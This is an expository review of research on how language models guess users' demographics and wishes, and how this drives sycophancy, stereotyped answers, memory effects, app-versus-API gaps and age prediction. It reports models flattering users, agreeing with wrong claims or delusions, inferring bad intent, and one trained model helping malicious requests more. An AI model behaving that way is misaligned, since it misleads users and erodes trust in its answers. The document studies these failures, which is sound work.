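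Suppose a job pays men £50,000 on average and equally qualified women £46,000, and a woman asks a model what salary to ask for. If the model answers £46,000, it has made a well-calibrated prediction of what she'll get but hasn't answered her question, and if she follows the advice, she'll help make the prediction true. Her sex is evidence of how employers have treated other women, not of what her work is worth, so the justified gap between the answers given to men and women is zero.

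Hiding her sex from the model wouldn't fully solve this. If the model averaged the two figures with equal weights, as in the discrimination-free insurance price, it would tell everyone to ask for £48,000. Men and women would get the same advice, but the underpayment of women would still lower the figure. £50,000 is a better answer for both. Sex could still affect tactics if some employers react badly to women who bargain hard. The model can discuss that with a user who raises it, without lowering the figure.

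A user's education can justify changing how a model explains an answer, but not the facts in it. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) holds that factual questions should get truthful answers whatever users disclose about themselves. The Russian villager might want a plainer explanation of ovulation than a biologist would, but the facts about when it occurs in the cycle are the same. Using shorter words for him could be useful tailoring if he has shown that he needs them. Refusing to answer is stereotyping, because nothing about fishing or folk music suggests that he shouldn't know.

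For universities and neighbourhoods, how much the answers should differ between groups depends on what users want, and race is an uncertain guide to that. Kantharuban and colleagues see a risk on both sides. For decades, American banks and landlords kept Black people out of many neighbourhoods, and a model that steers a Black user towards mostly Black areas without being asked may do something similar. But a model that ignores race may serve White users best, since its defaults already suit them. When a student says she is Black, a model can include historically Black universities alongside others that fit her grades and budget, and tell her why they are on the list. If she has mentioned only a hobby, there is much less reason to assume she wants them.

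## Sycophancy and the model's assumptions about what users want

A model that guesses who is asking may also guess what that person would like to hear. Suppose the retired nurse adds, "I reckon it's just a bug." A model might agree because it assumes older country people are wary of fuss and echoes that attitude, or because it thinks she wants comfort. Or it might treat her remark as evidence, since a nurse is more likely than most people to recognise a bug. The reply could be the same in each case, but the first rests on a guess about her opinions, the second on a guess about her purpose, and the third on a guess about her reliability. Correcting one of these guesses may not correct the others.

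### Matching the views of a presumed group

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the best-known early test of sycophancy in 2022. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes each item as a profile of a user who expresses an opinion, followed by a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The questions come from a survey of philosophers, a survey of language-technology researchers and a quiz that sorts Americans by their politics. A model counts as sycophantic when it picks the answer that matches the user's view.

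*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the finding by Perez's team that larger models agreed with the user more often, and that training on human feedback did not reduce this and sometimes increased it. Wei and colleagues saw the same increase with size in Google's PaLM models. When they tested false sums, almost every model rejected 1 + 1 = 956446 if asked neutrally, but the models tended to accept it if the user said they agreed with it. The user in their sample prompt is a professor of mathematics, so a model could have been deferring to an expert as well as pleasing the user.

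Newer models still tend to agree with the user's stated view. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the researchers' survey to GPT-5.4-mini, which matched the user's view 71.7% of the time. Instructing the model to put accuracy before agreement lowered this to 54.8%, close to the 50% expected on two-option questions if the model ignored the user's view.

Because the profiles in these tests state an opinion, a high score doesn't show that a model worked out the opinion from the user's group. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effects of group and opinion. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items that contained evidence for both the left and the right. The prompts included the user's political group (one of nine American groups, such as "Committed Conservatives"), a first-person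 opinion, both, or neither. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models moved towards the politics of the user's group even when the user had expressed no opinion. The table shows how much further right a model's comments moved for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones.

| Model | Group only | Opinion only |
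|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi followed the group closely but moved away from stated opinions. Across the 13 models, those that followed the group more tended to follow stated opinions less (rank correlation −.76), so a test of stated opinions alone would have passed the models that rely most on the group.

The most worrying prompts are those in which the user's stated identity and opinion conflicted. When a "Committed Conservative" gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS 120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. Kimi tends to move against stated opinions anyway, which may account for part of its shift. A group average is useful for estimating someone's opinion when they haven't given it, but this user had already given theirs. An insurer would make a similar mistake if it ignored a driver's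 own record and used the average for his class.

When both cues were present, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If the opinion is typical of the group, we would expect this from a model that weighs evidence sensibly, because the opinion adds little information once the group is known. But Fu and colleagues found the same shortfall when the opinion was untypical, which this explanation doesn't cover.

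The group cue was also very strong. The prompt described the group's politics and included a statement that the analysis was for a user with this background. A model could reasonably have read that as a request to tailor the comment. The results don't show that a name or a dialect would have a comparable effect.

Users may find the influence of a group label hard to notice. When the prompt contained no information about the user, the judges said that 18% of comments treated one side as the only defensible one. That share rose to 38% when the prompt included a stated opinion, but only to 30% when it included a group label, even though the label had clearly changed the comments.

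Agreeing with a user about politics isn't always an error, since many political questions have no settled answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model goes along with a claim it should correct or qualify. They wrote 3,298 messages, each in the voice of an invented person, and sent them to 14 models. Putting a paragraph about that person before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

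A paragraph about a different person made little difference, so the models must have been responding to the fit between the claim and the person making it. Each paragraph mixed facts about the person with facts about the groups they belonged to, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Memory features in deployed assistants can insert similar profiles before real questions.

### Assuming that the user wants reassurance

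A model with no information about a user's politics may still assume that the user wants to feel better. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) elicited this assumption by asking models about it.

In one version, the model read a message and listed three likely accounts of the user's state of mind, with a probability for each. When a user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o assigned a probability of .5 to annoyance at the signs, .3 to a wish for justification and .2 to rebellion against rules. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the accounts for questions about personal conflicts. For a sample of ordinary chats, the most common phrases were about creative writing.

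In the other version, the model scored the user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions. Cheng and colleagues expected six of them to go with more sycophancy:

- the user wants emotional support, company, a sense of belonging or validation
- the user is in the right
- the user knows more about the situation than the model does.

They expected less sycophancy when a model assumed that the user wanted information, practical help or objectivity.

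Human readers scored a sample of the same messages, and the larger models' scores matched theirs moderately well. When readers thought one message showed a particular wish and another did not, the larger models scored the first higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models then answered the messages, and a judge model rated the replies. The more a model assumed that a user needed emotional support, the more its reply validated the user's feelings and point of view, with an average rank correlation of .62. Replies also tended to accept the user's account of the situation more when the model assumed more strongly that the user was right, with a correlation of .47.

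A correlation of .62 is high for this kind of data, but it doesn't show that the assumption caused the reply. A tearful message could lead a model both to report that the user needs support and to write kindly, even if neither affected the other. Asking the model for its assumptions first could also make its replies more sycophantic than usual.

### Steering the assumption

To test the causal claim, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then steered each model along the probe's direction at strengths from −4 to 4 while it wrote.

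Steering the models towards the belief that the user wanted support or validation made their replies more validating and vaguer. Steering them towards the belief that the user wanted information or practical help made their replies less validating and made the models slightly less likely to accept a doubtful account of events, but had no significant effect on vagueness.

When Cheng and colleagues steered a model towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity, its replies became less direct, which was the opposite of what they expected. They suggest that a less objective reply is more opinionated and so more direct. The nurse asked whether to see a doctor. An "objective" reply might list several possible causes of weakness and note that people differ in when they seek help, but a blunt answer would serve her better.

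Cheng and colleagues found that steering had only weak and inconsistent effects on factual errors. They tested it on trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and on questions from cancer patients that rested on a false belief. They point out that a model needs precise medical knowledge to correct such a belief, which no assumption about the user's wishes can provide.

As described earlier, a probe's direction may track words instead of the user. A direction labelled "wants emotional support" might simply produce warm language. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but have some evidence against it. Steering with probes trained directly on sycophantic replies reduced sycophancy about as much as steering with the assumption probes. However, the quality of the replies, as scored by another model, fell by more than half in the worst case, compared with about a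 tenth at most for the assumption probes. If both sets of probes had found the same warm tone, we would expect similar drops in quality.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related pattern without looking inside any model. Their messages varied in how open the user was to disagreement. With no user profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages from the least open users and 14.0% of those from the most open. The messages may also have differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern from models that fit their answers to what the user seems to want.

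The assumption can also grow stronger during a conversation. Cheng and colleagues had three models score eight very long chats from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm while talking to AI systems. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for the assumptions linked to sycophancy rose as the chats went on. Llama 3.3 70B's scores fell, perhaps because it handles long texts badly. A rising score can be accurate, because people who are becoming more distressed do need more support. The danger is that the model may treat that need as a reason to agree with a delusion.

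### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues think that models assume people want reassurance because they have learned from conversations between people and apply what they learned to people talking to machines. To check whether the two kinds of conversation differ, they asked online workers what kind of support a message called for: information, esteem (such as reassurance) or emotional support. Some workers judged it as a message to another person, and others as a message to an AI. The table shows how often they chose esteem or emotional support.

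| Messages | Between people | To an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 48 written to hint at a wish for validation | 94% | 58% |
| 50 posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels | 68% | 54% |

The message is the same, but the reference class, F in the statistical syllogism, changes from people who say this to someone they know to people who type it to an AI. A smaller share of the second group expects comfort, so a model that learned mostly from the first would start with too much weight on comfort. This would be a default assumption about the user's purpose, alongside those about the user's age or country.

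The nurse's message shows how people in the two classes can want different replies to the same words. If she told a neighbour that she had no strength in her legs but wasn't one to fuss, she might well be hoping to hear that she'd be fine by Sunday. If she typed the same words to an assistant at nine in the evening, she would more likely want to know whom to ring.

The survey is flawed, however, because its wording differed between the two kinds of message. Workers who judged messages between people said what the asker was *seeking*, while those who judged messages to an AI imagined asking the question themselves and said what they would *expect*. Someone can want comfort without expecting it from an AI, so the difference in wording could account for part of the gap.

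Other evidence suggests that the gap is real, though perhaps smaller. In a further task with more closely matched wording, Cheng and colleagues again found that people expected more information and practical help from an AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which people rated how important it was to receive several kinds of support from either someone close to them or an AI. They looked to the close person especially for emotional support and esteem. This comparison is slightly different because it uses someone close to the person instead of a stranger on a forum.

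Even at 58%, most people expected comfort from the AI. A model that simply went with the likelier wish would reassure the user in either class. The correction matters only if the model also considers the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the user wants comfort, and suppose that comforting someone who needed facts does *r* times as much harm as giving facts to someone who wanted comfort. Comfort is then the better choice only if

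*p* / (1 − *p*) > *r*

With the figure for people, .94, comfort is better unless *r* exceeds about 16. With the figure for AI, .58, information is better once *r* exceeds 1.4. For the nurse, false comfort could mean a night at home with a heart attack, so on the second figure the assistant should plainly give her the facts, and it can do so kindly.

What people expect may also differ from what they like. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value they wanted from AI. They randomly assigned about 400 people to versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. Half discussed policy questions with the model, and half asked for help with emails. When simulated users kept pressing the model to change its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version.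 Participants nevertheless rated this version as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one. They rated the deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

Expectations can also change. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people often come to an AI for information, receive sympathy they didn't ask for, and return for more. It cites a US survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support. If models keep reassuring people, those who write to an AI may come to resemble those who write to a friend. The 58% would then rise, and the models' assumption would look better supported, but only because the models had acted on it.

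### Human ratings and written criteria

Models may learn this assumption from conversations between people, but they may also learn it from people's choices between two replies. Developers train models on these choices, and people may choose the reply that agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people's choices in one such dataset somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, though they also favoured truthful ones.

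Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at three collections. In the one from the earlier study, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable reply in 24.9%. In a collection designed to capture the values of people in five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which makes it harder to attribute to a desire for flattery. But if agreeing earns a reward mainly because users are mostly right, a model may still learn to agree with users who are wrong.

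Developers increasingly have another model do the rating, following written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony criteria rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on criteria for 20 values, and on opposite criteria for comparison. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the first set, and it was higher for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.

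These findings don't refute Cheng's explanation, since both stages of training could contribute. But the survey shows only that people expect different things of humans and of AI. An experiment would have to change the training text to show that it sets a model's assumptions about users.

### Training on descriptions of AI users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, did this with Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. They generated four sets of about 12,000 documents, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, describing how people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same 1,625 situations and differed mainly in the motive they gave users. In one situation, a researcher asks an AI to survey a field's literature. The "prosocial" researcher wants to make the findings accessible to others, the "self-advancing" one wants to build a career, and the "task" one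 just wants the survey done. The "antisocial" researcher leaves out contrary evidence to mislead funders.

Kumar and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each set, then gave each copy requests written with harmless, ambiguous or malicious intent. The antisocial model attributed bad intent to 78% of the harmless requests. The other models, including the original, did so for at most 2%. For ambiguous requests, the figures were 99% for the antisocial model and at most 23% for the rest.

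Before some requests, the researchers showed the models five earlier requests from the same person, made for either kind or exploitative purposes. This history made no difference to how often the antisocial model inferred bad intent from ambiguous requests. The original model inferred bad intent 9 percentage points more often after an exploitative history than after a kind one, and the other three trained models did so 26 to 29 points more often.

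A very suspicious starting point can't explain that zero by itself. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a user meaning harm, then receives a history that a well-meaning user would be ten times as likely to have as a malicious one. Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to about 91%. The antisocial model seems to have stopped treating the person's own record as evidence, which means setting Z to zero in the credibility formula.

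The antisocial model was also the least sycophantic. Using Cheng's method, Kumar and colleagues asked each model about the senders of 300 requests for advice, then scored its replies. The antisocial model's replies were the least validating, least evasive and least likely to accept the user's account. Yet it was more likely than the others to say that users wanted validation and less likely to say that they wanted objectivity.

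A model that assumes users want reassurance seems to become sycophantic only if it is also disposed to give people what it thinks they want. The antisocial model made this assumption but was not one of the most sycophantic. In the original Qwen model, stated assumptions about a user predicted how validating the reply was, with a correlation of .31. In the antisocial model, the correlation was close to zero (−.02). The .31 can't be compared closely with Cheng's .62, because Kumar and colleagues asked about a wish for validation rather than a need for emotional support.

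One example suggests that the antisocial model wasn't sycophantic because it interpreted requests for sympathy as manipulation. A user asked whether it would be wrong to refuse to help a husband haggle over an engine repair. The original model described the user as someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance in the marriage. The antisocial model described the user as someone using the job "as a tool for emotional leverage".

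This assistant was less helpful than the original with harmless requests (.79 against .87, where 1 is full help) and much more helpful with malicious ones (.27 against .03). A low sycophancy score can therefore come from contempt for users, and a developer who looked only at that score would have picked the worst of these models.

The prosocial model had a different weakness. In a game where players choose how much of $10 to entrust to someone else, it sent an average of $4.30 to a person who had been exploitative in all of their last ten exchanges. The antisocial model sent almost nothing. Kumar and colleagues note that some of the money may reflect generosity rather than misplaced trust. The best starting assumption about users is presumably the accurate one, and neither the kind nor the hostile set of documents was written to be accurate.

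The experiment gives Cheng's explanation some indirect support. The original model mentioned validation or reassurance in its account of the user for 27% of the advice requests. After training on any of the four sets, this fell to between 10 and 17%. All four sets describe people using AI to get things done, so they may have shifted the model's assumptions away from people who confide in each other and towards people who use AI. But training on reports and policy briefs may also have changed only the model's vocabulary. Documents that differed only in whether users wanted comfort or information would be a better test, but Kumar and colleagues didn't include any.

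The experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. Training on gloomy stories about bad luck didn't make the model suspicious of users, and training on documents about misbehaving AI didn't produce the same set of beliefs. The main results mostly held in a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Small amounts of text were enough to change what the model said about users in general. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed their account 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

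That finding matters because AI companies publish reports on how people use their products, including for fraud and other misuse, and later models may train on these reports. Kumar's documents were much more one-sided, so the size of any effect from the real reports is unknown.

### Treating the user's claim as evidence

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that when a model changes a correct answer to a factual question, it may be doing something useful to excess. Models should revise their answers when they receive new information, and a user's claim is information, though often of poor quality. Neither politics nor a wish for comfort explains why a model would change its answer in such cases.

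Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to answer A and 5% to answer B, and the user says the answer is B. If users are seven times as likely to say B when B is right as when it is wrong, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 27%, and the model should still answer A. If a textbook gives B instead, and textbooks are a hundred times as likely to give B when B is right, the probability rises to 84% and the model should switch. On this account, a sycophantic model gives the user's answer the weight it should give the textbook's.

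Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), using multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer and varied its source. Claims from experts, reference works and lookup tools changed the models' answers far more often than claims from users did. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched more often to the source's. A claim also had more effect when the prompt described its source as having a better record of accuracy.

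Still, an unsupported claim changed more answers when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

The researchers also tested whether the models' answers depended on who would see them. In some prompts, they told the model that only an independent grader would see its answer, and in others that the user would. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that a model knows the right answer but hides it to please the user. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models learned to agree by pleasing raters, because a habit learned that way could persist when the rater is gone.

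If deferring to users is part of a general readiness to update, reducing it could make a model update too little on good evidence. Shapira and colleagues also included questions that the models had first got wrong, along with a suggestion of the right answer. When the suggestion came from the user, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When it came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus's resistance to users was therefore partly a resistance to suggestions from any source. Prompts that warned against sycophancy also made the models less likely to follow good sources.

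The same thing happened in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers found the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that seemed to contribute most to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the parameters they found were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples. So sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections depend on some, but not all, of the same parameters.

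*BASIL* (2025), which compares models' estimates with those of an ideal Bayesian, shows how sycophancy can mislead a tester. Sycophancy makes estimates worse when a model already overreacts to evidence, but if the model underreacts, pressure from the user can accidentally push it towards the right estimate. Removing the sycophancy would then make the model less accurate, even though the underlying fault is that it underreacts to evidence.

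Wei and colleagues' early remedy for sycophancy risks teaching models to ignore users' opinions even when they are informative. They trained models on true and false claims, each paired at random with a user who agreed or disagreed, so the user's opinion did not indicate whether the claim was true. This made the models up to 10% less likely to repeat a user's view, but it worked only after they removed claims whose truth the model didn't already know. That restriction is sensible. A user's opinion shouldn't change the model's answer to 1 + 1, but it may be strong evidence when the model is unsure and the user is well placed to know.

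How much a user's word should count depends on which users we compare them with. The nurse is a good source on how her legs feel and what she has eaten since Tuesday. Her thirty years of nursing support her view that it is just a bug, but she is also a patient who says she doesn't fuss, and such patients tend to play down their symptoms. A model could reasonably believe everything she reports and still give little weight to her diagnosis.

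Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the parameters behind factual sycophancy also produce flattery or excessive validation. This fits Cheng's finding that steering a model's assumptions about what users want had little effect on factual errors. A developer who stops an assistant from comforting a nurse too readily will still have to test whether it agrees with her when her diagnosis is wrong.

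## Deployed assistants, company rules and users' own views

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the prompts sent to the model. The retired nurse would more likely use an app, where the company adds its own instructions to her message and may add notes saved from earlier chats. A few studies test such apps or close imitations of them.

### Real requests under different names

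ChatGPT can save a user's first name, and in 2024 it had one in about 15% of chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used this feature to run a paired-prompt audit of OpenAI's own models. They collected the opening messages of about 1.1 million real chats and had the models answer them again for users with different names. The names were typical of women or men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people.

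In one message from a public collection, a user asked for "5" simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The proportion of answers using each meaning changed with the user's name. This difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some".

A model may also give two users different answers by chance. To allow for this, GPT-4o compared each pair of replies without knowing which name had received which, and the researchers calculated

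net rate = P(pair fits a harmful stereotype) − P(pair fits the reverse)

If women and men each got education projects half the time, a quarter of pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would fit its reverse, so the net rate would be zero.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats but higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers also tested four models before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, and found rates roughly 3 to 12 times higher. They found no significant difference in the quality of the answers.

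A rate of 0.1% is tiny for any one user, but in a billion chats, 150 million would include a name, and 0.1% of those is 150,000 chats. At that scale, small affronts of the kind Bolinger describes can accumulate.

The figure also measures only the effect of the name. The requests were the same for every name, so the method can't detect differences that arise because groups write differently or ask about different things, a limit that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. In the salary experiments described earlier, topics mattered much more than groups. The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender because GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings less closely. The correlation was .86 for gender and .34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

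Rates were also about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the custom instructions that users write themselves.

### Memory and long conversations

An assistant may store much more about a user than a name. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then put each student's chat history before ten requests for advice, adapted from posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

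In another version, the researchers replaced the full history with a memory profile, a model-written summary of the user. The table shows the change in the rate of sycophantic replies, in percentage points.

| Model | Rate with no history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
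| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

There is only weak evidence that models flatter people more when they have more information about them. How accurately a model had described a student's personality made no significant difference, and neither did the student's gender or politics. Long chats written by a model, with no information about the user, also raised the rate by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may account for much of its effect.

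The students rated how closely political explanations from Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini matched their own views. Giving the models the history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer for students whose politics the model had guessed correctly. The inference about the user does seem to matter for this kind of sycophancy.

Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial assistants, because companies don't make them available to outside programs. The profiles they used imitate these features, and a company may select or word its notes differently.

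### The app and the model behind it

Researchers usually access a model through an API, a programming interface that leaves out much of what the app adds. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies mainly used APIs. To test whether the access mode matters, they sent the same Reddit quarrels to four models through both the API and the public website.

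Their clearest test used 1,000 quarrels, each told once by the person Reddit had sided with and once by the other party. The model had to judge whether each writer was in the wrong. The table shows how often it judged that neither was.

| Model | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

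For three of the models, a study using the API would have found only about half as much of this behavior as people see in the app. For DeepSeek, it would have found nearly twice as much. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but this doesn't explain why the API and the app differ, since both come from the same company. An unseen instruction in the app would be a simpler explanation. The score also doesn't distinguish a model that sides with whoever is writing from one that is reluctant to blame anybody.

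Klem and Peters measured three other forms of sycophancy, such as accepting the user's account of events, but relied on GPT-4o to detect them. Among replies on which two human readers agreed, the readers found this acceptance in 30% and GPT-4o flagged it in 52%. The one earlier comparison that Klem and Peters found covered overt praise in long chats. In that comparison, GPT-4o was more sycophantic through the API, and GPT-5 was about the same in both settings.

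Klem and Peters started a new chat for each quarrel, so earlier conversations can't explain the gap. Something in the app must explain it, but outsiders can't see the app's instructions or remove them one at a time. The product can also change during a study. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026, while Klem and Peters were still collecting answers, so they had to select the old model by hand.

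Laboratory experiments avoid these problems. Researchers can repeat them, read the activations and steer the model to test what caused an answer. They can also invent users who are rare in practice. In the experiment with invented biographies, Claude 3 Opus gave much worse answers only to foreign users with little education. A random sample of chats might contain so few of these users that the average would hardly change. But laboratory prompts can't show how often such a problem arises in real chats. Only the company can measure that on its own records, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the name study on the same private chats.

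### Age prediction as an openly chosen class

Assistants usually don't state their assumptions about a user, but OpenAI has made an exception for age. Its system classifies ChatGPT accounts as under 18 or adult, and the company has published the purpose of these classes and roughly how it assigns them.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used, patterns of use and the user's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. Topics are an uncertain cue, because a parent who asks for help with algebra homework every evening could look like a pupil.

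Since August 2026, users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom the system predicts to be under 18, have received a version called ChatGPT for Teens. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the assistant should not use romantic language with these users, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. This version also limits violent and sexual content and role play.

When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the more protective version. We can write the decision in the same way as Bolinger's test for the woman at the club. Let *p* be the chance that the user is a minor, *M* the harm of treating a minor as an adult, and *A* the harm of treating an adult as a minor. The teen version is better if

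*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *A*

If *M* is nine times *A*, the company should use the teen version for anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. Nine in ten users at that threshold would be adults, so a cautious default gives many adults the teen version even when the system works as intended.

ChatGPT's age-detection system makes errors in both directions. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults and that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, which would mean about 12 million minors were misclassified. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version. If there were also 900 million adult users and the system misclassified a hypothetical 3% of them, the teen version would have 88 million minors and 27 million adults, so almost a quarter of its users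 would be there by mistake.

An adult in this position can appeal by sending a live selfie or a government identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and tells OpenAI only the person's date of birth or an estimate of their age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. In January the company promised that misplaced users would always have a fast and simple way to appeal. According to its later help page, people whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version do have this option, but other accounts may not.

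Some of the adults TechRadar describes saw the check as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI made a guess about them without asking, and to correct it they have to provide better evidence than OpenAI used.

The prediction can also override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. This resembles the experiments in which stereotyped topics outweighed a user's stated gender, but it is easier to defend because a fifteen-year-old who wants the adult version has an obvious reason to lie about their age, whereas few people gain anything by misstating their gender to a chatbot.

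Outside testers found the opposite failure. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the assistant acknowledged it. The stated age was available to the model writing the replies, but the system that classes users as adults or teens evidently didn't act on it. Some caution may be justified, since people joke and play roles in chats, and new test accounts provide little history. Still, a plain statement of age is much better evidence than login time, and claiming to be 13, unlike claiming to be an adult, gains the user nothing.

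### What developers tell their models to assume

Anthropic sets a different default in its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the model should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should treat an unknown user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. It should adjust if there are signs that the user is a minor, but shouldn't make unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive evidence. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, so a low starting estimate of *p* makes more sense there than in ChatGPT, where people may join at 13.

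The constitution also lets a claim about the user change what Claude will discuss. For instance, Claude can say more about maximum doses of a medicine if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people sometimes pose as doctors to get round its limits. The nurse's thirty years on the wards would count in her favour, though less than if she were writing from a hospital's own system.

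OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under its 2025 editions, the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases it or which side the user takes. When a request is unclear, the assistant should state its assumptions or ask, depending on how serious a mistake would be. Failing to answer the Russian villager's question about ovulation arguably conflicts with both companies' rules.

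Eloundou and colleagues printed a more detailed instruction, which ChatGPT received in 2024 along with a user's custom instructions. According to the message, the user's profile was "not relevant to 99% of requests". The model was to judge how closely each request related to the profile, and to acknowledge the profile only if the request was directly related to it.

The word "acknowledge" is a weakness, because a model could obey by using the profile without mentioning it. That would make the profile's influence harder for users to notice.

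The results above show that the companies' products don't always follow these rules. Anthropic's constitution warns against sycophancy, but in Klem and Peters' test, Claude's app found both sides of the same quarrel blameless more than a third of the time.

### Choosing one reply for everyone who might be asking

Claude usually can't check who a user is, so the constitution suggests imagining all the people who might plausibly send a message in that context and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Because Claude will treat the same words from different people in much the same way, choosing a reply is more like setting a policy than making a single decision.

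In symbols, the best policy π is the one that maximises

Σₛ P(*s* | message) × V(π, *s*)

Here *s* is a kind of sender, and V(π, *s*) is the value of policy π if that sender wrote the message, including any effect on other people. The weights are the same as in the earlier formula for mixing groups, but this formula is used to choose an answer by its consequences rather than to predict one.

Suppose 1,000 people send the nurse's message. 980 of them have a passing bug, and the other 20 have an illness that can't wait until morning. The values in the table are invented.

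| Reply | Value to each of the 980 | Value to each of the 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest and drink plenty | 5 | −400 | −3.1 |
| Ring 111 tonight | 2 | 60 | 3.2 |
| Go to hospital now | −10 | 100 | −7.8 |

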